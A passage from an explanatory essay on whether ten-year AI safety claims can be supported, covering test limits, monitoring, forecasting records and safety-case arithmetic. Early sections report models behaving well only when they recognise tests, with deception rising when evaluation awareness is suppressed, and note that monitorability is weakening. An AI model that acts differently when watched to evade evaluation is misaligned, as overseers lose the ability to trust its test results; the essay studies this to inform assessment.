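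The paper illustrates the theorem with an agent that has to cross a grid containing deadly lava. Guardrails surround a bridge on the grid in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts the agent meets after deployment. One version of the agent avoids lava everywhere. Another finds its way by the guardrails and fails without them. A third takes a risky shortcut whenever guardrails are sparse. All three would pass every test, and the rule of three would put each one's failure rate at no more than about 0.3 percent, yet the second would fail about half the time after deployment. It learned to depend on the guardrails present in every test and has no hidden aim, but test results alone can't distinguish this weakness from a deliberate strategy.

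The theorem limits how confident clean test results can make an assessor. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a model behaves well only in tests. Clean results are equally likely whether or not this is true, so by Bayes' rule the chance stays at 2 percent however many tests the model passes. If such a model would certainly cause the harmful event within ten years, the assessor can never be more than 98 percent sure of safety on this evidence. The ten-year claim allows a 5 percent risk, which would leave 3 percent for all other dangers. An assessor who started with a 10 percent doubt could not support the claim with such tests.

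Real cues are often imperfect, which helps the tester. Santos-Grueiro also proves that

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any behaviour. I is the mutual information between the cues and the setting, which measures how much the cues reveal about whether the model is in a test. If a cue points to the right setting 60 percent of the time, both in tests and in use, then I is about 0.02 nats and V is at most about 20 percentage points. To keep V below 5 points, the cue could be right at most about 52.5 percent of the time.

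For rare harms, the ratio between the rates of harm in use and in tests is more useful than the difference. A model that does harm only when a cue that is right 60 percent of the time points to real use would do harm in 60 percent of real cases, but also in 40 percent of tests, so the tester would soon catch it. If nothing else separates tests from use, harm can be at most 1.5 times as frequent in use as in tests. With a cue that is right 99 percent of the time, harm can be 99 times as frequent, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 in tests becomes a bound of about 1 in 100 in use. If the cue is always right, the tests give no bound on harm in use.

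Evaluators can learn a great deal from tests that a model sometimes mistakes for real use, even if it recognises most of them as tests. They can also rely on records of real use, which come from the setting the safety claim is about, but collecting those records means already accepting the risk of using the system.

### What evidence from inside a model can add

Two models that produce the same outputs may still differ internally, so internal evidence can distinguish them. It can also reveal that a model is aware of being evaluated when the transcript doesn't show it. Anthropic reported that rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 were "significant, and not always verbalized".

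Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looks for unspoken awareness of being tested in a model's internal activations, then suppresses those representations to see how the model's behaviour changes. If the model behaves just as well afterwards, its good behaviour probably didn't depend on recognising the test. Suppression made Mythos Preview behave slightly worse, and it increased deception in Opus 4.7 by more than it had in earlier models. At least some of the good behaviour in these tests therefore seems to have depended on the models recognising them.

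An experiment of this kind measures the direction and size of the effect, which the 43 percent score does not. A developer could use the result to correct a failure rate measured in ordinary tests. The correction would be reliable only if the suppression removed all of the awareness and disturbed nothing else, and neither is easy to establish. Anthropic's risk report lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more widespread than the company believes.

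Internal evidence of good intentions is even harder to obtain. Santos-Grueiro points out that researchers don't yet know how to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than a superficial rule that happens to work under test conditions. Internal evidence can reduce an assessor's 2 percent doubt, but there is no agreed way yet to calculate by how much.

### Changes to the system

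A developer who solved the problem of recognised tests would still have tested only one version. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) ten weeks later, on 9 November. At that pace, ten years would bring about 50 versions. Fable and Mythos also share an underlying model but have different safeguards, so they count as two systems in a safety claim.

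A safety claim about one version of a model no longer applies once the developer retrains or replaces it. The new version may well be safer, but the old version's record doesn't measure its safety. The old version's failure-free years still justify moderate confidence in the new one, as a manufacturer's record with earlier products does for its next product, but the developer can't simply add those years to the new version's total. When a system rewrites itself, there are also general limits on how well the developer can predict the changes.

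New tools can invalidate a safety claim even if the model stays the same. Suppose an agent has read email for three years without causing harm, and its owner now lets it send email and make payments. The record contains no harmful payments because the agent couldn't make any. Removing a content filter can invalidate a claim in a similar way.

A claim may also need revision because people have learned more about the system, even if the system hasn't changed. In the September system card, Anthropic raised its qualitative judgment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", far less than ten years after making the earlier judgment. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

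### What freezing a system can exclude

An operator can prevent many of these changes by freezing the deployment. This means keeping the model, its tools and its filters fixed, controlling who may use the system and for what, and monitoring the inputs and actions for signs that conditions have shifted.

| Change | Effect on the claim | Whether a frozen, monitored deployment excludes it |
|---|---|---|
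| Retraining or replacing the model | Ends it | Yes |
| New tools or permissions, or weaker filters | Ends it | Yes |
| New kinds of users or tasks | Puts the use outside the claim's conditions | Yes, if the operator controls access |
| Outputs that become training data | Ends it when the system is retrained on them | Yes for this system, but other systems may train on them |
| New methods of attack | May raise the hazard | No, though a monitor may notice them |
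| People coming to rely on the system more | May raise the hazard | No, and a monitor may notice only slowly |

Monitoring helps by limiting how long a raised hazard lasts. Suppose the hazard is 0.3 percent a year for five years, then jumps to 3 percent a year because the system's surroundings have changed. If nobody notices, the chance of harm over the decade is about 15 percent. If the monitor detects the change within a month and the operator shuts the system down, the chance is about 1.7 percent. The lower figure assumes that the monitor detects the change itself. A monitor that detects only the resulting catastrophe does not reduce the chance of a first one.

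The monitor has to keep working too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening in newer models, some faster than AISI expected. This favours freezing the model, because a frozen model doesn't gain a successor's ability to reason without leaving a written trace. An operator who upgrades the model has to reassess the monitor as well as the model.

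Freezing a system weakens its security, however, because attackers get ten years to study a target that never changes and to share what they learn. If the operator fixes a weakness that attackers have found, the system is no longer frozen. If the weakness is left in place, the safety claim still technically applies, but the hazard rises.

A frozen model's outputs can also still affect its later inputs through the outside world. Freezing the model stops it from training on its own outputs, which removes the loop that Landry described between one version of ChatGPT and the next. But an agent that searches the web may read pages that it or its copies wrote earlier, and people may change their habits in response to its advice. The operator can log such inputs and compare them with the test inputs, but a gradual change in what people believe is much harder to log.

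Landry's larger worry is about this kind of change. On The Jim Rutt Show, he argued that feedback would destabilise how people make sense of the world and push humans out of economic decisions, and that the resulting environmental harm might not show up for decades but would over hundreds of years. Because this prediction is about a later period, ten years without harm would not be evidence against it, and it is not an objection to a claim that covers only ten years and names a different harm.

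### Where long records do support forecasts

Risks that change over time can still be forecast. An adult's risk of death doubles roughly every eight years, yet insurers can sell ten-year life policies profitably because the pattern is similar from one generation to the next and they have data on millions of lives. An insurer that had observed only a thousand 30-year-olds for a year, and knew nothing else about ageing, would badly underestimate the risk of death at 80.

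Evidence about a system can stay relevant for longer if changes to the system are controlled, as they are in aviation. A twin-engine airliner far from any airport is in danger if both engines fail. Under American rules, a manufacturer can use a good service record to qualify an aircraft for routes up to three hours from a suitable airport. The aircraft and engine type normally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours in service, with no more than about one in-flight engine shutdown per 50,000 engine-hours over the past year. Airlines must then keep the aircraft in an approved configuration and follow required maintenance procedures.

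The forecast is based on engine shutdowns, which are common enough to count and rarely hurt anyone because the aircraft can land on its other engine. Five hundred such twin-engine aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulate three million engine-hours a year. At the permitted rate, they would have about 60 shutdowns a year, so regulators could detect a doubling within months. Landry contrasted AI with bridges, for which engineers have equations, but regulators approve these long air routes partly on the basis of operating records.

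A system's safety record may no longer apply after an update. The Boeing 737 had been in service for decades when Boeing introduced the 737 MAX, which had larger engines and new flight-control software. The software could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The safety record of the older 737s included no flights with the new software, so it couldn't show how safe that software was.

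Some uses of AI could meet aviation's conditions. A postal service might freeze a model that reads handwritten addresses, count misdirected letters every week, and approve every change in advance. Handwriting changes slowly, mistakes are frequent enough to measure, and few people have a reason to attack the system. After several years, the model's record could support a forecast for the next ten. An agent that browses the web and acts on messages from strangers meets few of these conditions, since its inputs include whatever other people and AI systems send it.

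## Whether the stated probability can be checked

A single failure refutes the claim that a system is perfectly safe, but not the claim that it is 95 percent safe, which allows for failure in one case out of 20. Ten years without harm don't prove the 95 percent claim either.

### What one decade shows

The more likely an outcome is under one estimate than under another, the more it supports the first. Suppose a developer puts a system's chance of avoiding harm for ten years at 95 percent, and a critic puts it at 50 percent. A safe decade is 1.9 times as likely under the developer's estimate (0.95 against 0.5), while a failure is 10 times as likely under the critic's (0.5 against 0.05). An observer who started out undecided between the two would be about 66 percent sure of the developer's estimate after a safe decade and 9 percent sure of it after a failure.

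If the critic's figure were 90 percent, a safe decade would favour the developer's 95 percent by only 1.06 to 1. Telling the two figures apart, with a 5 percent chance of error in either direction, takes ten-year records of about 300 comparable, independent systems. The records must also be very accurate. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), AI agents determined how 1,499 forecasting questions had turned out, and an expert who checked 100 of the answers found four mistakes. If each system had a 95 percent chance of staying safe for the decade, about 15 of the 300 would fail. If the record-keepers wrongly blamed 4 percent of the safe systems for some harm, the count would rise to about 26, and the systems would look 91 percent safe.

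A ten-year claim also can't be fully checked until ten years after the developer decided to release the system. Checking a group of these claims early can mislead, because failures are known as soon as they happen but successes are known only after the full ten years. If 1,000 systems each have a constant risk of failure that just meets the claim, about 15 will have failed after three years, and those 15 will be the only settled cases. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of a 2008 forecast of Californian earthquakes over the next 30 years. The forecast put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 in one area at less than 10 percent, and in 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck there. The forecast may still be accurate, since the period it covers for the other areas runs until 2038.

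The worst failures may leave nobody to check the stated probability. Physicists once argued that particle accelerators are safe because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying the Moon or the stars. Tegmark and Bostrom objected in 2005 that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so people would have much the same evidence if such collisions often destroyed planets and the Earth had been lucky. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that an American accelerator had run for five years on a safety report with this gap before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed it out. Their corrected estimate still put the risk below one in a trillion a year, but they needed evidence about how planets form to reach it.

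### Which past cases to count

It is also unclear which systems are comparable. Suppose that, some decades from now, a company releases a new AI agent that can make payments. Of the company's 40 earlier models, one caused the harmful event within ten years, a rate of 2.5 percent. Of 60 payment agents from all companies, six did, a rate of 10 percent. The new agent belongs to both groups, so whether the records support the ten-year claim or count against it depends on which group the analyst uses. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A narrower group resembles the new system more closely but contains fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only the new system, which has no record yet.

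The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the difficulty also applies to degrees of belief. Someone who uses 95 percent to express a degree of belief still has to decide which past cases should guide it. Some accounts of probability avoid the problem, for instance by accepting any consistent set of beliefs. Hájek calls these "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why anyone should act on the resulting probabilities. He suggests treating every probability as relative to a stated description. The chance can then be 2.5 percent for the company's models and 10 percent for payment agents without conflict. This is a good reason for a safety claim to state its conditions, but Hájek concedes that people still have to decide which description to rely on.

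How much the choice matters depends on the harm. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe a spectrum with car insurance at one end and human extinction caused by AI at the other. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20 percent depending on the data used, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. For extinction caused by AI, they argue that the cases people have compared it with (the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people) don't help predict whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A claim about mistaken payments is much closer to car insurance.

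### Good records on short questions

Without a suitable group of systems, people might rely on the forecaster's record. Forecasters are calibrated if, for example, the events they consider 30 percent likely happen about 30 percent of the time. *The knowability of the future* compares the probabilities from about a million resolved prediction-market contracts with their outcomes, over periods from hours to years. The probabilities generally matched the outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), but they were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas.

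Calibration describes many forecasts together, so a well-calibrated forecaster can still give every system the wrong probability. Suppose 90 of 100 systems have no chance of causing harm and the other ten each have a 50 percent chance. A forecaster who puts the risk at 5 percent for all 100 is well calibrated, since about five will cause harm.

A good record on short-term questions may also be a poor guide to accuracy on long-term ones. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) answered questions about dangers to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers. Participants' accuracy on these had no significant correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so choosing the most accurate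 forecasters would not favour either a high or a low estimate. Individual participants were also no more accurate than a simple rule that current trends would continue. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat that rule either.

The participants badly underestimated AI progress. On four questions about it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and subject experts 24.6 percent. Forecasters did better over a single year in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which scores 421 people's predictions. Their median forecast was that the best AI would score 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7 percent. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached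 $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. These forecasters predicted test scores better than the effects on the world that a safety claim concerns.

Long forecasts can go out of date quickly, as forecasts about AI in mathematics have. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, in about 2054. A year later, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander,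 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters put the chance of a solution that year at 5 percent. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September, though confirming the result could take several years.

This evidence doesn't show that the 60 percent forecast was wrong, because the forecast doesn't specify how much of the probability belonged to 2026. The 5 percent forecast covers a single year, so it will be easy to score once the solution is confirmed. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 5 percent chance should happen one time in 20, but Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A ten-year safety claim depends on forecasts of AI progress, because the system's surroundings in the tenth year will include other people's AI systems.

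AI systems have become excellent forecasters. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But a safety claim is a conditional forecast, because it gives the chance of harm if a developer releases the system under stated conditions. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier. The institute is now using *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point to see how often each outcome occurs, but they cannot replay ten years of an AI system's real use in this way.

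### The chance that the argument is wrong

Because a single outcome is such weak evidence, most of the support for a ten-year claim has to come from the argument behind it. Ord and colleagues point out that a calculated risk is the risk only if the argument is sound. The total is

(risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in that case, the total risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure.

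Flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also consider a safety analysis for the American accelerator that needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing at least one error.

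The same reasoning applies to the certificate that put a chemical tank's ten-year risk at no more than 4.65 percent. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the model of the tank is wrong, and count that case as certain harm. The bound becomes

0.0465 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.056,

or 5.6 percent, which is too high for a claim of 95 percent safety.

Counting every wrong model as a disaster is pessimistic. The total stays below 5 percent if the chance of harm when the model is wrong is less than about 40 percent, but the engineer would have to justify that figure without using the model. Alternatively, better checking could reduce the chance of a wrong model to about 0.37 percent. The tank may also be much safer than the certificate can prove, so the calculation leaves the 95 percent claim unsupported but doesn't show that the tank is dangerous.

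Someone also has to vouch for the 1 percent, which leads back to Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers. Suppose every stage carries a 1 percent doubt, and harm is certain whenever a doubt turns out to be justified. After k doubts, the chance of safety is at least 0.9535 × 0.99ᵏ. This lower bound falls below the claimed 95 percent after one doubt. It stays above 90 percent for up to five doubts, above 50 percent for up to 64, and above 10 percent for up to 224.

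An endless series of such doubts would defeat any claimed probability above zero. In practice, people stop at some point and judge how much doubt remains overall. That judgment is a degree of belief that they cannot support with further proof. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be wrong too. They calculate that even someone who is 90 percent sure that it is wrong should raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

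The problem is worst for claims of extreme safety. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With a number that small, practically all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake in the estimate. By contrast, a one in a million chance of a mistake would make no noticeable difference to a risk of 5 percent.

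A second argument can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. If two arguments each support the 4.65 percent bound, and each has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total is 4.66 percent. Physicists used this approach for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, and that dangerous black holes that didn't evaporate would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. For an AI agent, a proof about its software container and a record of the agent's behaviour could be fairly independent. Two sets of tests would share a flaw if the model can detect that both are tests.

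### The dispute over expert numbers

When there is no suitable record or model, people often turn to experts' personal estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such estimates of existential risk from AI. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. Participants discussed their forecasts for months and were paid for persuading others, but few changed their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that how questions are worded and who is chosen to take part can distort expert surveys.

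Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can find out who is good at estimating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1 percent. If the two answer different questions, it takes about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better one will have the higher score, partly because the scores also depend on which questions each forecaster happens to get. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, and if all of those concerned events with a true probability below 1 percent, about 1,000 would do. Collecting that many would still be hard, but not hopeless. It is also much easier to check forecasts of risks near 5 percent than of risks near zero.

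Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and they don't think that even an expert's guess qualifies. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, such as limits on the open release of AI models.

The usual reply is that decision-makers need a number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against the launch. Doing nothing is also a choice, so decision-makers have to work with rough and disputed probabilities. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let others track who turns out to be right.

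A regulator deciding whether to approve an AI system's release has to judge its risk, but needing a figure doesn't make the figure accurate. Suppose a harmful event would do 20 times as much harm as releasing the system would do good. Release is then worthwhile on average only if the probability of the event is below 5 percent. A regulator who approves the system acts as if the risk were below that level, and one who refuses acts as if it were above, even if neither states a probability.

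Giving a range avoids some false precision. The regulator doesn't need to choose among the plausible estimates if they run from 1 to 4 percent, which all favour release, or from 8 to 30 percent, which all count against it. A range from 1 to 30 percent doesn't settle the question, but it shows that better evidence could change the decision. The ends of the range need support too, since "at most 4 percent" is itself an upper bound on the risk.

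A range can also show which assumption matters most. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10 percent of the world's people within a five-year period. Their median estimate for the years up to 2050 was 1 percent if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 5 percent if it progressed rapidly.

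Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that the risk could also be high, so the policies should do some good in that case too. For a ten-year safety claim, that would favour measures such as monitoring and a reliable way to switch the system off, which are a relatively small burden if the system is safe and may prevent a disaster if it isn't.

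### What can be checked early

If a ten-year claim comes with predictions for shorter periods, people can find out that it is badly wrong before the ten years are up. Lehmann recommends stating the probability for each year, so that others can compare the early years with what happened. One system's safe first month is almost no evidence, because the ten-year claim allows a steady hazard of only about 0.04 percent a month. Predictions about smaller, more frequent events are much more useful, and Ord and colleagues recommend testing a model of catastrophes against the lesser disasters it predicts.

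Some expert forecasts now include such events. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. These figures imply a chance of about 15 percent by 2031. The experts also predicted that losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI would reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progressed slowly and $31 billion if it progressed rapidly. Checking these predictions would test the forecasters' view of the world rather than any one system.

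For a single system, developers can check the parts of the argument separately. Suppose an AI service receives 50,000 dangerous requests a year. A filter lets through one in 1,000 of them, and a monitor fails to stop one in 10,000 of those that remain. The service should then cause harm about 0.005 times a year, which gives a ten-year risk of 4.9 percent. Testers can measure both failure rates before release. If the monitor missed none of 30,000 test requests, they could be 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that its failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000.

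After release, the developer can count near misses, which are requests that get past the filter but not the monitor. If the argument is right, there should be about 50 a year, so 12 or 13 in the first three months. If there are 50 in that time, either the filter is worse than the developer thought or dangerous requests are more common. The ten-year risk is then about 18 percent if the monitor works as expected, and the developer can withdraw the claim before anyone is hurt.

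A normal number of near misses is weaker evidence. The calculation assumes that requests that get past the filter are no more likely than others to get past the monitor. If the monitor stops all 50 in the first year, its failure rate on such requests could still be as high as 6 percent, which would mean about three harmful events a year. Confirming the one in 10,000 rate from near misses alone would take 30,000 of them, or 600 years of operation. Testers can find requests that get past the filter much faster by searching for them, although these may differ from the ones real users send.

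## The view that claims should be conditional and renewed

On the fourth view, a safety claim should cover a short period and a stated use, and should lapse unless someone renews it. A developer who is ready to withdraw a claim after repeated near misses has less reason to promise ten years at the start. For example, a company might claim that until 31 March, one version of its payment agent, with listed tools and customers, has at least a 99.9 percent chance of making no unauthorised payment above $1 million. The claim would end early if the company changed the model or its tools, or if the monitor stopped more than 20 bad payments in a month.

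According to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), aircraft makers already work somewhat like this. On the first day of service, assurance has to cover only the first few aircraft for the first few months, not the whole life of every aircraft of that type. The failure-free hours from those months then help to support a claim about the next period.

### How a safety case is built

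The usual support for such a claim is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers have long written them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential proposal for AI, distinguishes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system can be trusted even though it could do harm. The fourth kind, for much more powerful systems, might rely on the judgment of credible AI advisers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that AISI made safety cases a research topic in 2024 and that its researchers have since built templates based on this scheme.

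*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a template about cyberattacks. Its top claim, that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", is supported by two narrower claims, that the system would not make conventional attacks more dangerous and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Nobody can test a system for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the argument for the second of these relies partly on a promise that the developer will detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This allows one day for monitoring to detect the attack, five for staff to revise the safety case, and one to take the system offline.

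Each of these claims needs evidence, such as the results of a shutdown drill. Each step of the argument also has a side-claim, which states what must be true for the step to be valid. Here one side-claim would be that the three deadlines cover everything that must happen between the attack and the shutdown. The developer also states all its assumptions, such as that attackers cannot disable the monitor.

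Then people look for doubts that could overturn a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, calls these defeaters. The developer has to refute each one, change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt and show that the remaining risk is small. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) presents this search as a remedy for confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only evidence that supports what one already believes. Barrett and colleagues want the team that wrote the case to search first, then coworkers who had no part in writing it, then outsiders. They mention an outside review that found a missile-defence system might launch by accident.

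### Why multiplying confidence can mislead

A probability in a safety case can be part of the claim, like the 95 percent in Landry's example, or it can express how confident an assessor is that the argument for the claim is right. A developer can trade one against the other, because it is easier to be confident that losses above a stated sum have at most a 5 percent chance than that a system poses no cyber risk at all. Barrett and colleagues report Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to put the number inside the claim if the number is what matters, because the argument then has to justify it.

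Assessors have often calculated their confidence in an argument by multiplying their confidence in each of its parts. The seven-day promise has seven parts, including side-claims, so Barrett and colleagues calculate that an assessor would need to be about 99.3 percent confident in each part to be 95 percent confident in the promise. They doubt that anyone could be that confident, and the promise is only a fragment of the full case.

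Part of this difficulty comes from multiplying the confidence levels of an argument's parts. Suppose an argument has seven parts, each with 99.3 percent confidence, and a reviewer notices an unstated assumption and adds it as an eighth part with the same confidence. The product falls from 95.2 to 94.5 percent, although the system is the same and the argument is more complete. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that thorough cases tend to get lower scores for this reason.

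Multiplication also understates confidence when claims separately support the same conclusion, because it treats every claim as necessary. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example in which engineers want to show that a program has no unreachable code, meaning leftover instructions that should never run but might after a fault. Tests make them 95 percent confident, and an automatic analysis of the code makes them 90 percent confident. Multiplying gives 85.5 percent, which is lower than the tests alone justify. If the two methods go wrong independently, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent, so the engineers can be 99.5 percent confident.

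Suppose an assessor has confidence of 90, 85 and 80 percent in three claims. Bloomfield and Rushby show how much the conclusion depends on how the claims are related:

| How the three claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they depend on one another | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 61% |
| All are needed, and each is more likely to be true if the earlier ones are | 76% |
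| Each covers a separate share of the dangers (50, 30 and 20 percent) | 86.5% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, for overlapping reasons | 90% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, for independent reasons | 99.7% |

The 76 percent uses assumed values of 89 and 95 percent for the later claims, given the earlier ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended multiplication but now advise against it for general use, because the results are always very low and hardly reflect the structure of the argument. Their new method can also give a result that is too low. If the engineers are only 90 percent sure that their two methods are independent, it multiplies 99.5 percent by 0.9 and gives 89.55 percent, which is again lower than the confidence from the tests alone. Doubt about whether the second method adds anything shouldn't reduce the confidence that the first one justifies.

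For the seven-day promise, however, multiplication is correct. Each deadline matters only if the developer met the one before, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the estimates already take this into account. With Barrett and colleagues' illustrative values, confidence in the promise is about 22 percent.

Some engineers avoid probabilities and count doubts instead. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that records, say, 18 out of 20 doubts resolved. The score is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether the other two doubts are trivial or fatal.

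### Three safeguards around a robot

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply this kind of arithmetic to an AI agent. A caregiver tells a robot in a home for elderly people to visit three rooms before 3 pm, check on the residents, bring water if they need it, and not disturb anyone who is resting. A language model turns the instruction into a plan, which has to get past three safeguards:

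- The user layer checks the plan against the instruction and the home's rules. It would reject a plan that sent the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on.
- The operational layer checks that the surroundings are ones the robot is certified for. If a clinical procedure is under way in one room, it blocks that visit.
- The functional layer controls the robot's movements, for instance by limiting the force of its arm as it hands over a glass.

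The paper gives these layers probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 of doing their jobs. If the layers are independent, the chance that all three do their jobs during one round of visits is the product, 0.787. About 21 percent of rounds would then include some failure, though often a minor one, such as a plan that leaves out the water.

The layers are independent if a failure in one makes failures in the others no more or less likely. That is doubtful if they use the same language model, since a confusing instruction might mislead two of them at once. Without any assumption about dependence, the three numbers imply only that the chance is between 0.77, if the failures never coincide, and 0.90, if they overlap as much as possible. Bensalem and colleagues also consider a case in which the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later. They raise the other two figures to 0.94 and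 0.96 for plans that have passed the earlier checks, which makes the product 0.857.

Shared weaknesses therefore make this robot look slightly safer than the product suggests, because its failures fall in the same rounds. They have the opposite effect on backups. If any one of the three layers could prevent a certain accident by itself, the chance of stopping it would be 99.96 percent with independent layers, but a weakness common to all three could lower it to 95 percent. Before using such a product, a reader has to know whether the system needs every layer to work or only one.

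The paper also presents one of its formulas as a lower bound on safety, but it is an upper bound. The formula adds the chances that each pair of layers fails together and gives 0.830, while the paper's exact formula gives 0.826 for the same inputs. The first figure is higher because adding every pair overcounts the rounds in which all three layers fail.

Bensalem and colleagues call their inputs illustrative. They chose the values in light of published results for other systems, and nobody measured them on a robot like this one. The probabilities also apply to one round, not to a period. If the chance of completing a round without a failure is 0.787, the chance of completing ten in a row is about 9 percent. If every failure counted as the harmful event, a robot that made one round a day could meet the ten-year claim only if it failed in no more than about 1.4 of every 100,000 rounds, a rate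 some 15,000 times lower than the one in the example. Bensalem and colleagues add that all the probabilities have to be estimated again whenever the language model changes, which is an argument for claims that expire.

### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight-hour, is the best-known target of this kind. It is based on the rule that such a failure should be too unlikely to expect even once in the entire life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, so the limit works out to roughly one in a billion per hour.

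Other industries use a four-level scale from IEC 61508, an international standard for programmable safety equipment. For equipment that works continuously, the strictest level allows between 1 and 10 dangerous failures per billion hours, and the loosest between 1,000 and 10,000. The ten-year claim's hazard of nearly 600 per billion hours would fall in the second-loosest level.

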